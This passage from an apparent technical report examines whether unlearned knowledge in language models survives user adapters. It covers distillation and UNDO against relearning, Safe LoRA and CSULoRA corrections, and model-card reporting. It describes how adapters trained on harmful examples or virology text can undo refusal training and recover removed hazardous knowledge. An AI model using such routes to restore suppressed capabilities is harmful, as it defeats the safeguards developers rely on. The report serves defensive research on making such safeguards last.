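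In practice a developer has no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They tried GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly on forget-set text. One model had to forget Korean, and another had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. To measure relearning, they trained each model on the forget set for 500 steps at ten learning rates and reported the fastest recovery. Distillation slowed relearning with every method, and in some cases the student came close to a model that never had the forgotten material.

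The weakest result was RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was poor. The RMU teacher scored 62% on the arithmetic it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the rest, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested a cheaper method, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

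(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random one. At α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the old model is left. A larger α slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted material, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

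The savings were measured on small models built for the purpose, and the one test on an ordinary model was less impressive. For Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP topics, Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 and repaired the model with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of its original training data. UNDO made relearning slower but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Larger values of α did too much damage to repair with so little text. MMLU accuracy was 55% for the original model, 49% at α = 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is the score expected from guessing.

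In the small models, repair at α = 0.6 took 20% to 35% of the training data. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what Lee and colleagues used. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one can get most of the benefit with little extra compute by unlearning the large model first.

### Compatibility against resistance

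Nobody appears to have loaded an old adapter onto a distilled model, so what follows is inference. A student trained from random weights can behave like its teacher and still represent text quite differently. The contract adapter's A matrix picks out directions that carried useful information in the original model. In the student, those directions would carry different information, so the adapter would compute its corrections from the wrong inputs and add them in the wrong places. A virology adapter would fail for the same reason, and the student would resist old adapters mainly because none of them work on it.

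The contract adapter could lose its skill and also damage the student's other abilities, as weight changes from distant checkpoints did on OLMo 2. A developer who releases a distilled model should therefore tell users that old adapters don't fit, because the adapters could still load without an error.

UNDO might allow a compromise, since a small α leaves the weights closer to the original. The developer could make versions with different values of α and measure on each one how much of its skill the contract adapter keeps and the recovered share with a virology adapter. If the recovered share falls well before the skill does, some value of α will preserve most of the skill and keep recovery low. If both fall together, the developer has to choose between keeping the skill and preventing recovery.

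The conflict may be less strict than this suggests. Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning in image classifiers but only weakly in language models. The CIR results also suggest that forgetting can last if unlearning does not damage the rest of the model, and avoiding that damage would not require moving the weights far. An unlearning change that affected only how the model processes biology text would not affect the contract adapter. It is still unclear whether such a change would also withstand an adapter trained on virology.

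The unlearning method also determines what the developer should tell users whose adapters have lost quality. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, users should keep old adapters that pass the test, since retraining them on the new release could undo the suppression. If the model was distilled, users should retrain their adapters, since the old ones probably don't work and retraining is less likely to bring back the removed knowledge.

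### Correcting the adapter instead

When only a few adapters cause trouble, it may be easier to change them than the model. Methods for doing this come from work on refusal. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, started from two checkpoints, one with safety training and one without, and computed the difference between them for each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Hsu and colleagues treat the output directions of V as the ones that matter for safety. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto those directions, so PD keeps only the part of the adapter change D that lies along them. If the cosine similarity between D and PD is above a threshold, Safe LoRA leaves the layer unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces D with PD. They also use VVᵀ/‖V‖ in place of P, which is about 250 times faster to compute and often worked better.

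In the harshest test of Safe LoRA, an adapter trained on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 3% to 96%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3%. When the training data also included 1,000 dialogue summaries, correcting about 11% of the layers reduced the share from 45% to 9%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%.

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the correction gentler. It splits D into four parts, according to whether each part lies inside or outside V's dominant input directions and inside or outside its dominant output directions. It keeps the part that is inside both and multiplies each of the other three by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is that part's squared size divided by a reference value. The reference value is the squared size of the kept part plus 5% of the total squared size. For example,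 if the kept part makes up 15% of the total, the reference is 20%. A part that makes up 60% then has λ = 3 and shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one that makes up 5% has λ = 0.25 and keeps 80% of its size.

The adapters' training data contained 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and how well it followed detailed instructions, the skill the ordinary examples taught.

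| Adapter | Llama-3.2-3B: complied (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: skill (%) | Gemma-3-4B: complied (%) | Gemma-3-4B: skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Uncorrected | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

Safe LoRA failed completely on the Llama model at its default threshold, so its success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. The compliance figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which would count an incoherent or useless answer as compliance. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also warn that V is only a proxy for safety and may include changes unrelated to it, since a chat model differs from its base model in many ways.

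U is a cleaner difference in this respect, because only unlearning separates the two models. A developer could use U instead of V, but nobody seems to have tested this, and the arithmetic shows the methods would need to change.

The main problem with Safe LoRA's projection is that it ignores sign. If the adapter's change D were exactly −U, it would lie entirely within the directions of the unlearning change U, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged even though it cancelled all the unlearning. Suppose that for some input, U adds 1 to a layer's first output, while D adds −0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second. D and its projection have a cosine of 0.8, so at a threshold of 0.5 Safe LoRA would leave D unchanged. If it did project D, it would keep the −0.8, which cancels most of the unlearning, and remove the 0.6, which may be the adapter's useful skill.

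To protect unlearning, the correction has to instead remove the part of D that lies along U's directions, which leaves 0 and 0.6. This changes only the adapter's B matrix and doesn't change the adapter's size. With the four-part split, the developer could make a more precise correction by shrinking only the part that both responds to U's inputs and writes to U's outputs. An adapter that writes in U's directions only when the input is a contract would be mostly unaffected.

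Two details also matter because U is small and probably has high rank:

- For a square matrix of full rank, the exact projection P equals the identity, so PD is just D, and removing it would delete the whole adapter. The developer has to keep only U's strongest directions. CSULoRA keeps enough of them to account for 95% of V's squared size, but for U that could still be a large number.
- The faster version divides by ‖V‖ instead of its square, so its result depends on how large V is. An NPO change of size 0.75 spread evenly over a hundred matrices would have a size of 0.075 in each. The formula would then keep at most 7.5% of any part of D, so subtracting the result would remove almost nothing. Dividing by ‖U‖² would avoid this.

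Even a well-designed correction would address only cancellation. It wouldn't detect an attention-only adapter that disturbs RMU's edited layers from outside, or a virology adapter that supplies the facts from its own matrices. The developer also can't correct adapters on other people's computers. A site that hosts adapters could correct them on upload, and users could correct them locally, provided both releases are available to compute U. The corrected adapter needs the same test as the original.

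### What the model card should say

A model card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. If the developer advertises that a model has forgotten something, the card should report whether this remains true when users add adapters. A table like the following would be enough (all figures are invented).

| Old adapter | Forget-set score without and with adapter (%) | Original model with adapter (%) | Recovered share | Skill kept on own task |
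|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | 30 → 31 | 69 | 3% | 96% |
| Virology papers | 30 → 42 | 68 | 32% | 85% |
| Both stacked | 30 → 45 | 67 | 41% | – |
| Random, same size | 30 → 30 | 70 | 0% | – |

The card should give each adapter's exact version, its rank, the layers it covers and the strength at which the developer loaded it. It should also state the number and type of questions, the numerical precision of the model, and an uncertainty range for each recovered share. If the developer reports that an adapter brought nothing back, the card should include the limit they set for the equivalence test.

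Results for new adapters belong in a separate table, because an old adapter that restores nothing doesn't show that the unlearning will survive further training. The developer should also state in the model card whether the unlearning is merged into the weights or supplied as a removable file, and whether old adapters are expected to work at all.

The developer can't test adapters it has never seen, so a company that uses private adapters with the released model has to run the test itself, on the combination it deploys.
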